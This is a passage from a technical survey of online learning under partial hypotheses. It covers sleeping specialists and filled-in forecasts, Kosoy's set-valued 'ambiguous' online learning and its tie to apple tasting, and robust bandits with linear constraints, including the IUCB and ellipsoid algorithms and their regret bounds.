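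*Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Combinatorial Thompson Sampling in Sleeping Semi-Bandits* (2026) studies networks where an adversary controls which links are available but the average rewards stay fixed. It analyzes Thompson sampling, which randomly draws a plausible set of average rewards and acts as if they were true. Earlier guarantees for this method required availability to be random.

### Abstaining as agreement with the learner

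A specialist looks like a hypothesis with parts missing, but there is a way to fill them in. Assign the learner's own forecast $p$ to every sleeping specialist. If $W$ is the total weight of the awake ones, the learner's average becomes

$$p(y) = \sum_{i \in E_t} w_{t,i}\,x_{t,i}(y) + (1-W)\,p(y) .$$

The forecast appears on both sides of the equation, but the only solution is the average of the awake specialists, as before. Bayes' rule then multiplies each sleeping specialist's weight by $p(y_t)/p(y_t) = 1$. So the specialist algorithm is ordinary Bayesian inference on completed models. *Putting Bayes to sleep* (Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth) compares a sleeping specialist to a citizen who doesn't vote and so endorses the choice of those who do.

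Koolen and colleagues used this reading in 2012 to handle data on which a few models, out of many, take turns predicting well. Exact Bayesian inference over all such schedules is NP-hard. They instead pair each model with every possible pattern of waking and sleeping, and choose a prior under which these infinitely many specialists reduce to two weights per model. The drawback is that the regret bound counts each switch twice, because one specialist has to fall asleep and another has to wake up without coordination between them.

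Filling in missing forecasts also lets a learner add experts over time. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) assigns each expert on an infinite list the learner's own forecasts until that expert's starting round, so the learner needs to run only finitely many experts in any round. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) likewise assigns sleeping experts the weighted average of the awake experts' forecasts.

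### Restricting what a forecast covers

Kosoy notes that for forecasts of the next observation alone, the copying rule is a case of sleeping experts. So is any rule that fixes the probabilities of the next observation on some rounds and leaves the other rounds open, at least when there are finitely many possible observations. A specialist can skip rounds, but it must give a full forecast whenever it predicts. The hypothesis "the next number is odd" is not a specialist, because it predicts on every round but fixes only the parity.

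Filling in also works for some hypotheses beyond this boundary. Suppose the odd-number hypothesis uses the learner's odds between 1 and 3, so that its forecast is the learner's forecast $p$ conditioned on "odd". If it has a weight of 0.2, and the other models together give 0, 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, then solving for $p$ gives $p = (0.32, 0.39, 0.16, 0.13)$. This forecast makes 1 three times as likely as 3, as the other models do.

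Each odd number multiplies the hypothesis's weight by $1/p(\text{odd})$, here $1/0.52$. If the prior weight is 1/100 and every number is odd, the sum of $-\ln p_t(\text{odd})$ therefore always stays below $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, as it does for the copied bits.

Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, also reach such guarantees by letting each expert have its own loss function. A sleeping expert uses a loss function that is always zero. An expert on parity could use the log loss of the probability given to "odd" or "even". Suppose the outcomes are binary and the loss functions reward honest forecasts and satisfy a convexity condition called mixability. Chernov and Vovk use defensive forecasting to prove that the learner's regret against each of $N$ experts can then be as small as if all the experts had the same loss function. They expect the result to extend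 easily to larger sets of outcomes.

The sensor hypothesis, under which every reading has a probability of at least 0.1, needs a more general rule for filling in. One that works for any credal set $C$ over finitely many outcomes is to use the member $q$ of $C$ with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(q\,\|\,p)$ from the learner's forecast:

| Hypothesis in this round | Credal set | Filled-in forecast |
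|---|---|---|
| Sleeping specialist | all distributions | $p$ itself |
| Awake specialist | one distribution | the specialist's forecast |
| "The next number is odd" | distributions on 1 and 3 | $p$ conditioned on "odd" |
| Noisy sensor | all probabilities at least 0.1 | $p$ with low values raised to 0.1 and the rest scaled down |

The learner again needs a $p$ that equals the weighted average of forecasts that depend on $p$. It can find one by choosing $p$ to minimize the weighted sum, over all hypotheses $i$, of the distances $\min_{q \in C_i} D(q\,\|\,p)$. This is a convex problem, much like the one Kosoy suggested for making the forecaster computable. It has a unique solution if some complete model with positive weight gives every outcome a positive probability.

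Suppose the next outcome really follows some distribution $\mu$ in $C$, perhaps one that an adversary picked after seeing $p$. The logarithm of the hypothesis's weight then grows on average by

$$D(\mu\,\|\,p) - D(\mu\,\|\,q) \;\ge\; D(q\,\|\,p) .$$

The inequality is a standard property of the closest point in a convex set. Since the weight cannot exceed 1, the expected sum of the distances $D(q_t\,\|\,p_t)$ over all rounds is at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the prior weight. For the sensor, a forecast that gives some reading a probability of 0.02 or less is at least 0.084 away from the credal set. With a prior weight of 1/100, the learner makes such a forecast in at most 55 rounds on average.

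So for predicting the next observation, specialists and incomplete models differ less than Kosoy's examples suggest, and the learner also gets a rate. The extension loses some of the specialists' robustness, because the bound for the sensor holds only on average and only while the hypothesis is true, whereas the specialist bound holds on every sequence. Unlike Kosoy's theorem, the sensor bound covers only forecasts one step ahead, because the weights change only in response to the next outcome.

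## Learning which outcomes are possible: set-valued hypotheses

A hypothesis such as "the next number is odd" lists the possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities. A learner can make predictions of the same kind. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy asks how many mistakes such a learner must make before its predictions are neither too narrow nor too wide.

### Two ways to be wrong

In each round the learner sees an instance $x$, such as the past motion of a car. A hypothesis $h$ maps each instance to a set $h(x)$ of allowed labels, taken from a finite set $Y$. One hypothesis in the class, $h^*$, is true, and an adversary may pick any label in $h^*(x)$. The learner predicts a set $\alpha$ and then sees the adversary's label $y$. Its prediction is correct if

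$$y \in \alpha \subseteq h^*(x).$$

The learner makes an *overconfidence* mistake if $\alpha$ excludes $y$, the label that occurred, and an *underconfidence* mistake if $\alpha$ includes a label that $h^*$ forbids. One of Kosoy's examples is a messaging app that suggests emojis. Its suggestions are correct if they include the emoji the user picks and none would be out of place. In an earlier setting, Moran and colleagues capped the size of $\alpha$ to stop the learner from predicting every label, whereas here the true hypothesis determines when a prediction is too wide.

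The learner sees every overconfidence mistake immediately but gets no signal after an underconfidence mistake, so it can repeat the same one many times.

The criterion does not require $\alpha$ to equal $h^*(x)$, because no learner could guarantee that. The adversary may never use some of the allowed labels, just as a driver may never floor the pedal. The learner then cannot find out that those labels were possible, but its predictions can be correct without them. Kosoy contrasts this with work by Cohen and colleagues, who assume that labels are drawn uniformly at random from the true set, so that every allowed label eventually appears.

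A hypothesis class is easy to learn if its allowed sets are nested, as with a car whose maximum acceleration is unknown. The learner can always predict the smallest set that fits the data, so it is never underconfident, and each overconfidence mistake eliminates at least one hypothesis. Learning is harder when the surviving hypotheses disagree about which labels to forbid and none of them is the safe choice.

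### Three classes with different rates

Suppose the instances are the points 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the labels are 0 and 1. At a *forced* point only the label 1 can occur, and at every other point both labels can occur. The number of mistakes depends on what the learner knows about where the forced points are:

| Forced points | Optimal number of mistakes in $N$ rounds |
|---|---|
| All points except one unknown point | 1 |
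| Only one unknown point | order $\sqrt N$ |
| Any set of points | $N$ |

If all points but one are forced, the learner predicts $\{1\}$ until a 0 appears. That costs one mistake and identifies the exception.

If any set of points may be forced, the adversary can make the learner err in every round by asking about a new point each time. If the learner predicts $\{1\}$, the adversary shows a 0. If the learner predicts both labels, the adversary shows a 1, and the point turns out to be forced.

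With a single forced point, the adversary needs more rounds and asks about the same point repeatedly. If the learner predicts $\{1\}$, the adversary shows a 0 and moves on to a new point. If the learner predicts both labels, the adversary shows a 1 and stays. It stops when the number of overconfidence mistakes so far, plus the number of times the learner predicted both labels at the current point, reaches $m$. If the current point is the forced one, predicting both labels there was also a mistake each time, so the learner has made $m$ mistakes in total. This takes at most $m + (m-1) + \dots + 1 = m(m+1)/2$ rounds, so in 10,000 rounds the adversary can force 140 mistakes.

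The learner can come close to that number. Over 10,000 rounds, it predicts both labels the first 100 times a point comes up, and after that it predicts $\{1\}$ unless it has seen a 0 there. It is underconfident only at the forced point, at most 100 times. Each other point can make it overconfident at most once, and only after 100 rounds there, so this happens at most 100 times in total. If the learner instead saw the full set of allowed labels after each round, it could predict both labels until it saw the forced point and would make only one mistake.

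Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the optimal number of mistakes for any class is constant, of order $\sqrt N$, or of order $N$.

### The adversary's plan as a tree

The proof represents the adversary's plans as trees. Suppose exactly one of three points $a$, $b$ and $c$ is forced. The adversary above, with $m = 2$, then has five ways to play, depending on the learner's predictions:

| Learner's predictions | Labels shown | Forced point | Overconfidence mistakes | Underconfidence mistakes |
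|---|---|---|---|---|
| both at $a$, both at $a$ | 1, 1 | $a$ | 0 | 2 |
| both at $a$, $\{1\}$ at $a$, both at $b$ | 1, 0, 1 | $b$ | 1 | 1 |
| both at $a$, $\{1\}$ at $a$, $\{1\}$ at $b$ | 1, 0, 0 | $c$ | 2 | 0 |
| $\{1\}$ at $a$, both at $b$ | 0, 1 | $b$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\{1\}$ at $a$, $\{1\}$ at $b$ | 0, 0 | $c$ | 2 | 0 |

Each row is a path from the root of a tree to one of its leaves. In general, every node of such a tree holds an instance, the branches below it are labels the adversary may show, and every leaf holds a hypothesis that allows all the labels on its path. One branch at each node is the fallback, which the adversary takes when the learner's prediction includes all the labels on offer. A branch on the path to a leaf counts as a mistake in two cases:

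- The branch is not the fallback. The adversary took it because the learner had excluded that label, so the learner was overconfident.
- The branch is the fallback, and the leaf's hypothesis forbids one of the labels on offer. The learner's prediction included that label, so the learner was underconfident.

The rank of a tree is the smallest number of mistakes on any of its paths. The *ambiguous Littlestone dimension* of a class is the largest rank of any of its trees. It extends the ordinary Littlestone dimension, which gives the optimal number of mistakes when each hypothesis allows a single label.

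Kosoy proves that the optimal number of mistakes in $N$ rounds is the largest rank of any tree with depth at most $N$. To achieve it, the learner tracks, for each surviving hypothesis, how many mistakes it would have made so far if that hypothesis were true. It then picks the prediction that minimizes the worst-case final count. An ordinary learner needs only one count because it sees all its mistakes.

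With three points the dimension is 2, and with $n$ points it is $n-1$, the maximum for any class of $n$ hypotheses. The ordinary Littlestone dimension of a class of that size is at most $\log_2 n$. For a million hypotheses, the maximum number of mistakes therefore rises from 19 to 999,999, although an adversary needs a very long game to force that many.

The trees also show why no class has a rate between constant and $\sqrt N$. A class of infinite dimension has trees of every rank, but they might be so deep that mistakes come very slowly. Kosoy shows that any tree of rank $m^2$ contains a smaller one of rank $m$ and depth at most $m^2$. The proof follows the fallback branches down from the root, keeps $m$ nodes where caution can be a mistake, and trims the side branches in the same way. By induction, each side branch has depth at most $(m-1)^2$ below its first node, so the whole tree has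 depth at most $m + (m-1)^2 \le m^2$. An infinite dimension therefore forces at least $\lfloor\sqrt N\rfloor$ mistakes in $N$ rounds.

An algorithm based on weights keeps the number of mistakes near $\sqrt N$ if the class has finite ordinary Littlestone dimension $L$, counting each allowed set as a single label. If $L$ is infinite, the adversary can force a mistake in all $N$ rounds.

### Raising the weight of neglected hypotheses

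Kosoy's weighted aggregation algorithm is a relative of exponential weights. For a finite class it works as follows:

1. Discard every hypothesis that forbids a label the adversary has shown.
2. Give each surviving hypothesis $h$ the weight $\mu^{w(h)}$, where $\mu$ is slightly above 1 and $w(h)$ is the number of rounds in which the learner predicted a label that $h$ forbids.
3. Predict every label that hypotheses with at least a share $\nu$ of the total weight allow.

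Unlike Hedge, which lowers an expert's weight when the expert does badly, this algorithm raises a hypothesis's weight when the learner would have done badly if that hypothesis were true. The more underconfidence mistakes the learner may have made by ignoring a hypothesis, the more weight it gets.

The proof tracks the total weight $Z$, which starts at the number of hypotheses $|\mathcal H|$. After an overconfidence mistake, the proof also multiplies every surviving weight by $\mu$, which leaves their shares unchanged. The learner had excluded the label that appeared, so the hypotheses that allow it held a share of less than $\nu$ of the total weight, and the mistake multiplies $Z$ by less than $\mu\nu$.

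If the learner did predict the label, the only hypotheses that gain weight are those that forbid some other predicted label. Let $D$ be a number such that, in any set of labels, at most $D$ of them are enough to check: a hypothesis that allows those labels allows the whole set. Hypotheses that forbid a given predicted label hold at most a share $1-\nu$, so $Z$ grows by at most a factor of $1 + D(\mu-1)(1-\nu)$. The two factors are equal when

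$$\nu = \frac{1 + D(\mu-1)}{\mu + D(\mu-1)},$$

and both are then at most $1 + D(\mu-1)^2$. The true hypothesis always survives, and its weight is $\mu$ raised to the number of mistakes. Since that weight cannot exceed $Z$, the number of mistakes is at most

$$\frac{\ln|\mathcal H| + D(\mu-1)^2 N}{\ln \mu}.$$

With the best choice of $\mu$, this is about $2\sqrt{D N \ln|\mathcal H|}$ for large $N$. Kosoy bounds the growth of $Z$ more loosely and gets a result proportional to $D$ instead of $\sqrt D$.

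$D$ is at most the number of labels and can be much smaller. If the labels are cells of a grid with $d$ coordinates and each hypothesis allows a box of cells, the lowest and highest cells in each coordinate are enough, so $D = 2d$ no matter how fine the grid is.

Now suppose exactly one of 1,000 points is forced, and the game lasts 10,000 rounds. Here $D = 1$, because a hypothesis that allows 0 at a point allows both labels there. The best $\mu$ is about 1.026, which makes $\nu$ about 0.975. At first, 999 of the 1,000 hypotheses allow a 0 at any given point, so the learner predicts both labels. If the same point keeps coming up with the label 1, the hypothesis that it is forced gains 2.6% in weight each time. After about 125 such rounds, that hypothesis holds more than 2.5% of the total weight, and the learner switches to $\{1\}$. This is much the same strategy as the one designed for this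 class. The algorithm's general bound of about 530 mistakes is weaker than that strategy's bound of 200, but it needs no analysis of the particular class.

For infinite classes, Kosoy builds a finite list of experts using the method from expert advice. Each expert simulates a learner that sees the full allowed sets, and the experts differ in their assumptions about when that learner errs and what the correct sets were. For a fixed set of labels, this gives a bound of order $\sqrt{L N \log N}$.

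### Apple tasting

The same three rates had already appeared in a problem that David Helmbold, Nick Littlestone and Philip Long studied in 2000. For each apple, a learner decides whether to taste it or throw it away. Tasting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one are both mistakes, but the learner must taste an apple to find out whether it was rotten. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter, which gets no correction when it hides a legitimate email because the user never sees it.

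Kosoy translates one problem into the other:

| Apple tasting | Set-valued prediction |
|---|---|
| The apple is good | Only 1 is allowed |
| The apple is rotten | 0 and 1 are both allowed |
| The learner tastes it | The learner predicts $\{1\}$ |
| The learner throws it away | The learner predicts both labels |

Throwing away a good apple becomes an underconfidence mistake, and tasting a rotten one becomes an overconfidence mistake. The missing feedback also carries over, because when the learner predicts both labels, the adversary can always show a 1, which is allowed everywhere and so reveals nothing. For deterministic learners, the optimal number of mistakes is the same in both problems. The class with one forced point corresponds to an orchard where exactly one variety is good. The learner's strategy for that class corresponds to discarding each variety about $\sqrt N$ times before tasting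 it. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, credit a similar strategy to Helmbold, Littlestone and Long.

Chase and Mehalel also prove that a deterministic learner can keep its mistakes over $T$ rounds to at most order $\sqrt{L T \log T}$, and that for some classes it cannot do better. By the equivalence, Kosoy's upper bound for infinite classes grows at the right rate for some classes, including the logarithmic factor. The class with one forced point does not need that factor. Kosoy lists the $\sqrt{\log N}$ gap between the general upper and lower bounds as an open problem, and the remaining question is which classes need the extra factor.

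The equivalence does not hold for randomized learners. Raman and colleagues show that a randomized apple taster can keep its mistakes to order $\sqrt{L T}$, without the logarithm. In the set-valued version, randomizing can at most halve the number of mistakes. The difference arises because randomly tasting a rotten apple always reveals that it is rotten, whereas in the set-valued version the adversary can show a 1 at a point where both labels are allowed, which reveals nothing.

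The rates also change if the learner can choose the order in which it sees the apples. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) find a fourth rate for this case. It grows without limit, but no faster than the logarithm of the number of apples.

### Hypotheses with undefined points

In 2021 Noga Alon, Steve Hanneke, Ron Holzman and Shay Moran developed a theory of *partial concept classes*, whose hypotheses may be undefined at some points. If a hypothesis is true, the points where it is undefined never come up. For example, a rule that separates two kinds of data by a line can be undefined near the line, which expresses the assumption that no data fall there. In Kosoy's setting, a hypothesis that is undefined at $x$ corresponds to the case $h(x) = \emptyset$. A sleeping specialist is the opposite case, because it allows every label on the rounds it skips.

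Two standard results still hold after this change. A class is learnable from random samples exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and learnable online exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For partial classes, *Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes* (2023) defines both dimensions as before, except that a hypothesis counts only where it is defined. The result for random samples needed a completely different proof for partial classes, according to *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025). Kosoy uses the partial-class version of the Littlestone dimension for $L$, since an allowed set may be empty.

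### When one correct answer is enough

A chatbot only has to give one acceptable answer, not list them all. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, studies learners that name a single label and are right if it belongs to the correct set. This can be far easier than predicting the whole set. With one forced point, a learner that always answers 1 is never wrong, so the $\sqrt N$ mistakes come entirely from having to say whether 0 is also possible. For any finite class $\mathcal H$ that contains a true hypothesis, some learner makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal H|$ mistakes, even if it sees only one correct label per round.

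Without a true hypothesis, the feedback matters much more. The benchmark is then the hypothesis whose set is exactly right most often, and regret is the learner's number of wrong answers minus that hypothesis's number of wrong sets:

| Feedback after each round | Regret after $T$ rounds |
|---|---|
| One correct label | can grow in proportion to $T$ |
| One correct label, and whether the learner's answer was correct | at most order $\sqrt{L'\,\lvert Y\rvert\, T\log T}$ |
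| All correct labels | at most order $\sqrt{L'\, T\log T}$, and constant for some classes |

Here $L'$ is a version of the Littlestone dimension suited to each kind of feedback.

A class with one instance and three hypotheses is enough to show the contrast. The labels are 1, 2 and 3, and the hypotheses allow $\{2,3\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{1,2\}$. In each round the adversary reveals a label drawn uniformly at random, which gives the learner no information about the rest of the correct set. Let $j$ be the label the learner answers most often on average, so that it answers $j$ at least a third of the time on average. When the revealed label is $j$, the adversary makes $j$ the only correct answer. Otherwise it makes the two labels other than $j$ correct.

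The hypothesis that forbids $j$ is then wrong in a third of the rounds on average, and the learner is wrong in at least four ninths. The expected regret is at least $T/9$, or 1,000 after 9,000 rounds. If the learner sees the full correct sets, there is an algorithm that keeps expected regret on this class below 1.6, however many rounds are played.

### Noise and probabilities

Kosoy's results all assume that some hypothesis in the class is true, and they can fail after a single exception. If a user of the messaging app once picks an emoji that makes no sense in context, the weighted algorithm permanently discards the best description of that user's habits. Kosoy reports that preliminary attempts to drop the assumption suggest the classical methods do not apply.

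Chase and Mehalel give such a theory for apple tasting. If the best hypothesis makes $k$ mistakes, a deterministic learner for a class with the $\sqrt T$ rate makes on the order of $\sqrt{Tk}$ mistakes, and a randomized one on the order of $k + \sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. For $k = 100$ and $T = 10{,}000$, that is about 1,000 mistakes for the deterministic learner and 200 for the randomized one, ignoring constants.

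The translation does not carry this theory over to sets, because a prediction is underconfident only relative to a true hypothesis, whereas an apple is good or rotten regardless of the hypotheses. Without a true hypothesis, the learner needs another standard for when a prediction is too wide. The hypothesis that most often allowed the observed label is a poor choice, since a hypothesis that allows every label always has the highest count. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* raises a similar objection to a definition of regret by Joshi and colleagues.

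Sets of labels also cannot express partial knowledge of probabilities, such as that in the noisy sensor hypothesis. Kosoy proposes, as future work, hypotheses that map each instance to a set of probability distributions. No single observation could then refute the sensor hypothesis, so the learner would have to discard hypotheses on statistical evidence. In Kosoy's work on robust bandits, the learner already learns credal sets from such evidence, but Kosoy evaluates it by its reward, not by whether its predictions were too wide.

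## Choosing actions under a partial hypothesis: robust bandits

A learner whose forecasts converge to a true partial hypothesis can still choose actions poorly. In a robust bandit, success is measured by reward instead of forecasts. The learner repeatedly chooses among arms, and its partial hypotheses describe what may follow each choice. It tries to earn, on average, almost as much as it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis from the start.

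### The game and its benchmark

A robust bandit has a set $X$ of arms, a set $D$ of possible outcomes, a known reward function $r(x,y)$ and a class $\mathcal H$ of hypotheses. Each hypothesis $h$ assigns a credal set $h(x)$ of distributions over outcomes to every arm $x$. One hypothesis $h^*$ is true, but the learner doesn't know which. Each of the $T$ rounds has three steps:

1. The learner picks an arm $x_t$.
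2. The adversary picks a distribution from $h^*(x_t)$. Its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.
3. The learner sees an outcome $y_t$ from that distribution and receives the reward $r(x_t,y_t)$.

Under hypothesis $h$, the guaranteed value of an arm and the maximin value of the whole problem are

$$v_h(x) = \min_{P\in h(x)} E_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)], \qquad V_h = \max_{x\in X} v_h(x).$$

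The learner's robust regret is

$$R_T = T\,V_{h^*} - E\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^T r(x_t,y_t)\Bigr].$$

Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and another has an expected reward that can be anything from 0.3 to 0.9. The guaranteed values are 0.5 and 0.3, so the maximin value is 0.5. A learner that always takes the first arm has no robust regret, even if the second would have given 0.9 every time. Kosoy acknowledges that using the framework means accepting this weaker notion of regret, and one could object that such agents are too pessimistic.

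Kosoy objects that the usual benchmark, the best arm in hindsight, isn't well defined here, because the adversary responds only to the arm the learner picks.

Even where comparing a learner with the best arm in hindsight makes sense, the learner may be unable to do nearly as well as that arm. Suppose one of a million arms gives a reward of 1 in every round and the rest give 0. In 1,000 rounds, a learner with no information about which arm is best has at most one chance in a thousand of finding it, so its expected regret against that arm is nearly 1,000. Theories of adversarial bandits exclude this case by limiting the number of arms or by assuming that the reward depends regularly on the arm, for example linearly. In a robust bandit, only the credal sets have to depend regularly on the arm, so the adversary can make the reward differ sharply between two nearly identical arms, as drivers could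 in the traffic example.

### When several hypotheses are true

When an environment satisfies several partial hypotheses, the regret bound holds for each of them. Suppose a learner's robust regret is at most $B_T$ whichever hypothesis in the class is true. In any environment that satisfies $h$, then,

$$E\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^T r(x_t,y_t)\Bigr] \ge T\,V_h - B_T .$$

Now take an environment that satisfies two hypotheses, with maximin values of 0.4 and 0.6. The left side is the same for both because it is the reward of one learner in one environment. That reward is therefore at least $0.4\,T - B_T$ and at least $0.6\,T - B_T$, and the second bound is stronger. If $B_T = 20\sqrt T$, the learner averages at least 0.58 per round over a million rounds.

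Appel and Kosoy state this consequence for any number of true hypotheses. The average reward is close to or above the largest of the true hypotheses' maximin values. The learner never has to identify the true hypotheses, and a true but uninformative hypothesis does no harm. False hypotheses matter only because they enlarge the class, which usually increases $B_T$.

The guarantee does not cover what the hypotheses imply together. Suppose a safe arm always gives reward 0.5, and a second arm produces outcome $a$, $b$ or $c$, with reward 1 for $b$ and 0 for the others. One hypothesis is that the second arm never produces $c$, and another is that it never produces $a$. Under either hypothesis alone, the second arm's worst-case reward is 0, so both hypotheses have a maximin value of 0.5. If both are true, the second arm always gives reward 1, but a learner that always chooses the safe arm still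 satisfies both regret bounds. As in forecasting, the designer can rule this out by adding the intersection of the two hypotheses to the class.

### Linear constraints

With many arms, a learner needs some connection between them, so that playing one arm teaches it about others. The main results concern hypotheses that put linear constraints on the expected outcome. In the version studied in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, by Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak, the arms and the outcomes are vectors in two balls, and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis has matrices $B$ and $C$ and a vector $d$, and it allows every distribution whose mean $y$ satisfies

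$$Cy + Bx + d = 0 .$$

For example, let the arm be a number $x$ between −1 and 1, let the outcome be a point $(y_1,y_2)$ in the unit disk, and let the reward be $y_1 + \tfrac12 y_2$. The true hypothesis is that $y_1$ equals $0.6x$ on average. The adversary controls $y_2$ within the disk. At $x=1$ the mean outcome lies on the vertical chord $y_1 = 0.6$, where $y_2$ runs from −0.8 to 0.8, so the guaranteed value is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. At $x=-1$ it is $-0.6-0.4 = -1$. The best arm is $x=1$, and the maximin value is 0.2.

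Another condition, transversality, prevents the constraints from being tangent to the ball. If the chord were at $y_1 = 0.99$, the adversary could lower $y_2$ to −0.14, but at $y_1 = 1$ the chord shrinks to a point and $y_2$ must be 0. An error of 0.01 in the learner's estimate of $y_1$ would then cause an error of 0.14 in the worst-case value of $y_2$. A number $S$ between 0 and 1, here 0.8, measures how far a hypothesis stays from tangency, and the regret bounds grow with $1/S$.

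### Why rewards alone are not enough

In ordinary bandits the learner sees only its reward. In the disk example, it could not identify the rule from the reward alone. A reward of 0.5 at $x=1$ could come from $y_1 = 0.6$ and $y_2 = -0.2$, or from $y_1 = 0.1$ and $y_2 = 0.8$, and the adversary can vary $y_2$ to disguise $y_1$. A learner that sees both coordinates can average $y_1$ separately.

A reward is a single number, so a linear equation on it alone either fixes it or leaves it free. Kosoy notes that every such hypothesis is therefore either an ordinary stochastic bandit arm or no restriction at all. A hypothesis could instead use an inequality, such as "the expected reward is at least 0.6", but Kosoy reports that simple examples of this kind often have poor regret bounds.

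An example in eleven dimensions suggests why. Let the arms and the hypotheses be unit vectors. Under hypothesis $\theta$, arm $x$ has an expected reward of at least $\theta\cdot x$, so the maximin value is 1, at $x=\theta$. The adversary gives a reward of exactly 0.9 on every arm with $\theta\cdot x\le 0.9$, and $\theta\cdot x$ on the rest. The arms with higher rewards cover only about one part in 30,000 of the sphere, and until the learner tries one, each reward shows only that the arm just tried is not among them. If $\theta$ is random, the expected regret over 10,000 rounds is more than 800, compared with 1,000 for a learner that never finds one of these better arms. If the hypothesis instead fixed the expected reward at exactly $\theta\cdot x$, eleven well-chosen arms would be enough to determine $\theta$, apart from noise.

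### IUCB, the first algorithm

Kosoy's first algorithm for linear constraints, from the 2024 thesis *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, is IUCB, short for "imprecise upper confidence bound". It keeps a confidence set of hypotheses that fit the data so far and repeats one cycle:

1. Find the hypothesis in the confidence set with the highest maximin value.
2. Play that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome is precise enough to narrow the confidence set substantially in some direction.
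3. Discard the hypotheses that fit the average badly.

The learner can safely act on the most favorable hypothesis. If the outcomes fit, the learner earns about as much as that hypothesis guarantees, which is at least the true maximin value. Otherwise, the learner can discard the hypothesis along with others like it. The hypotheses lie in a vector space of dimension $D_Z$, and Kosoy shows that the confidence set becomes thin in the relevant directions after on the order of $D_Z^2$ cycles, up to logarithmic factors.

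The resulting regret over $N$ rounds is of order

$$R\,S^{-1} D_Z^2\, D_W^{5/6} \sqrt N ,$$

up to logarithms and a term that barely grows with $N$. Here $D_W$ is the number of constraints, and $R$ depends on how the unknown parameters enter them. The number of arms does not appear. According to Kosoy, the thesis also proves that no bound of this general form can do without $R$ and $S$.

The factor in front of $\sqrt N$ can be very large. For the patient with an unpredictable symptom, Kosoy calculates $S=1$, $R\le 12$, $D_Z = 10$ and $D_W = 5$, which makes the factor about 4,600 even without the constants. With a factor that large, the regret bound would give a doctor who prescribes once a month no useful guarantee within the patient's lifetime.

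Appel and Kosoy later reduced the dependence on dimension from $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$. Their method separates estimating from deciding. It gets its estimates from a simulated prediction market, much as Kosoy's forecaster does. The learner then randomizes over arms so that it either earns a good reward or gains information that distinguishes the hypotheses. Neither method comes with a bound on computing time.

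### An ellipsoid of past outcomes

Kosoy and Pathak's learner for the two-ball setting runs in polynomial time. It keeps a summary of the outcomes it has seen instead of a set of hypotheses.

The idea is to join the arm and the mean outcome into one vector $w = (1,x,y)$. The vectors that satisfy the true constraints form a linear subspace $\mathcal L$. In the disk example these are the multiples of vectors $(1,\,x,\,0.6x,\,y_2)$, so $\mathcal L$ has three dimensions out of four. Without noise, the learner could simply collect the directions it had observed. With noise, every average is slightly off, and it would soon collect directions outside $\mathcal L$. So it keeps an ellipsoid,

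$$E_V = \{w : w^{T}V^{-1}w \le 1\},$$

which is long in well-observed directions and thin in the others. The matrix $V$ starts as the identity divided by $n$, so the ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius $1/\sqrt n$. The learner then works in blocks of $n$ rounds:

1. For each arm $x$, treat an outcome $y$ as possible if $(1,x,y)$ lies in the ellipsoid.
2. If some arm has no possible outcome, play such an arm for the whole block. Otherwise, play the arm whose worst possible outcome gives the highest reward.
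3. Average the block's outcomes to get $\bar y$. If $\bar w = (1,x,\bar y)$ lies outside the ellipsoid, add $\bar w\bar w^{T}$ to $V$, which stretches the ellipsoid far enough to include it.

The learner considers something possible only if it resembles past observations. It therefore tends to underestimate what the adversary can do and overrate the arms, so it is optimistic in much the same way as IUCB.

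Suppose there is no noise in the disk example and the adversary begins by keeping $y_2$ at 0.3. The learner plays $x=1$ for a block and sees an average of $(0.6, 0.3)$. Other arms still have no possible outcome, so it may next play $x=-1$, where it sees $(-0.6, 0.3)$. The ellipsoid now also contains $(1, x, 0.6x, 0.3)$ for every $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, so the learner has estimates for arms it has never played. It settles on $x=1$, which it values at 0.75, and earns 0.75 per round while $y_2$ stays at 0.3. If $y_2$ drops to $-0.8$, the block's average falls outside the ellipsoid. The learner stretches the ellipsoid and lowers its estimate to 0.2, the true maximin value. Its reward never falls below 0.2 after the first two blocks.

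### Few surprises and accurate estimates

The regret bound comes from counting two kinds of blocks. Call a block informative if it changes the ellipsoid.

There cannot be many informative blocks. Each one more than doubles the determinant of $V$, since

$$\det(V + \bar w\bar w^{T}) = \det V\,(1 + \bar w^{T}V^{-1}\bar w) > 2\det V .$$

The determinant starts at $n^{-q}$, where $q$ is the number of coordinates of $w$. It can't grow too large, because every $\bar w$ has squared length at most 3. So the number of informative blocks is at most of order $q\log n$. The learner may do badly in each of them and lose reward of order $n$.

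In an uninformative block the learner does nearly as well as the benchmark. An average over $n$ rounds is typically within about $1/\sqrt n$ of the true mean, and Kosoy and Pathak prove that every vector in the ellipsoid is therefore within about $1/\sqrt n$ of $\mathcal L$. The reward of such a vector can be at most about $1/\sqrt n$ below what the true hypothesis guarantees for its arm, so the learner underestimates each arm's value by at most about that much. The learner picks the arm with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least $V_{h^*}$ minus about $1/\sqrt n$. Since the block was uninformative, its average outcome was among those the learner thought possible, so its average reward was at least the estimate. The block's regret is therefore at most about $n \times 1/\sqrt n = \sqrt n$.

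There are at most $T/n$ uninformative blocks. Without logarithms and constants, the total is

$$R_T \lesssim n + \frac Tn\sqrt n = n + \frac{T}{\sqrt n},$$

and $n = T^{2/3}$ makes both terms equal to $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, that means blocks of 10,000 rounds and a regret of order 10,000.

### Penalties and early stopping

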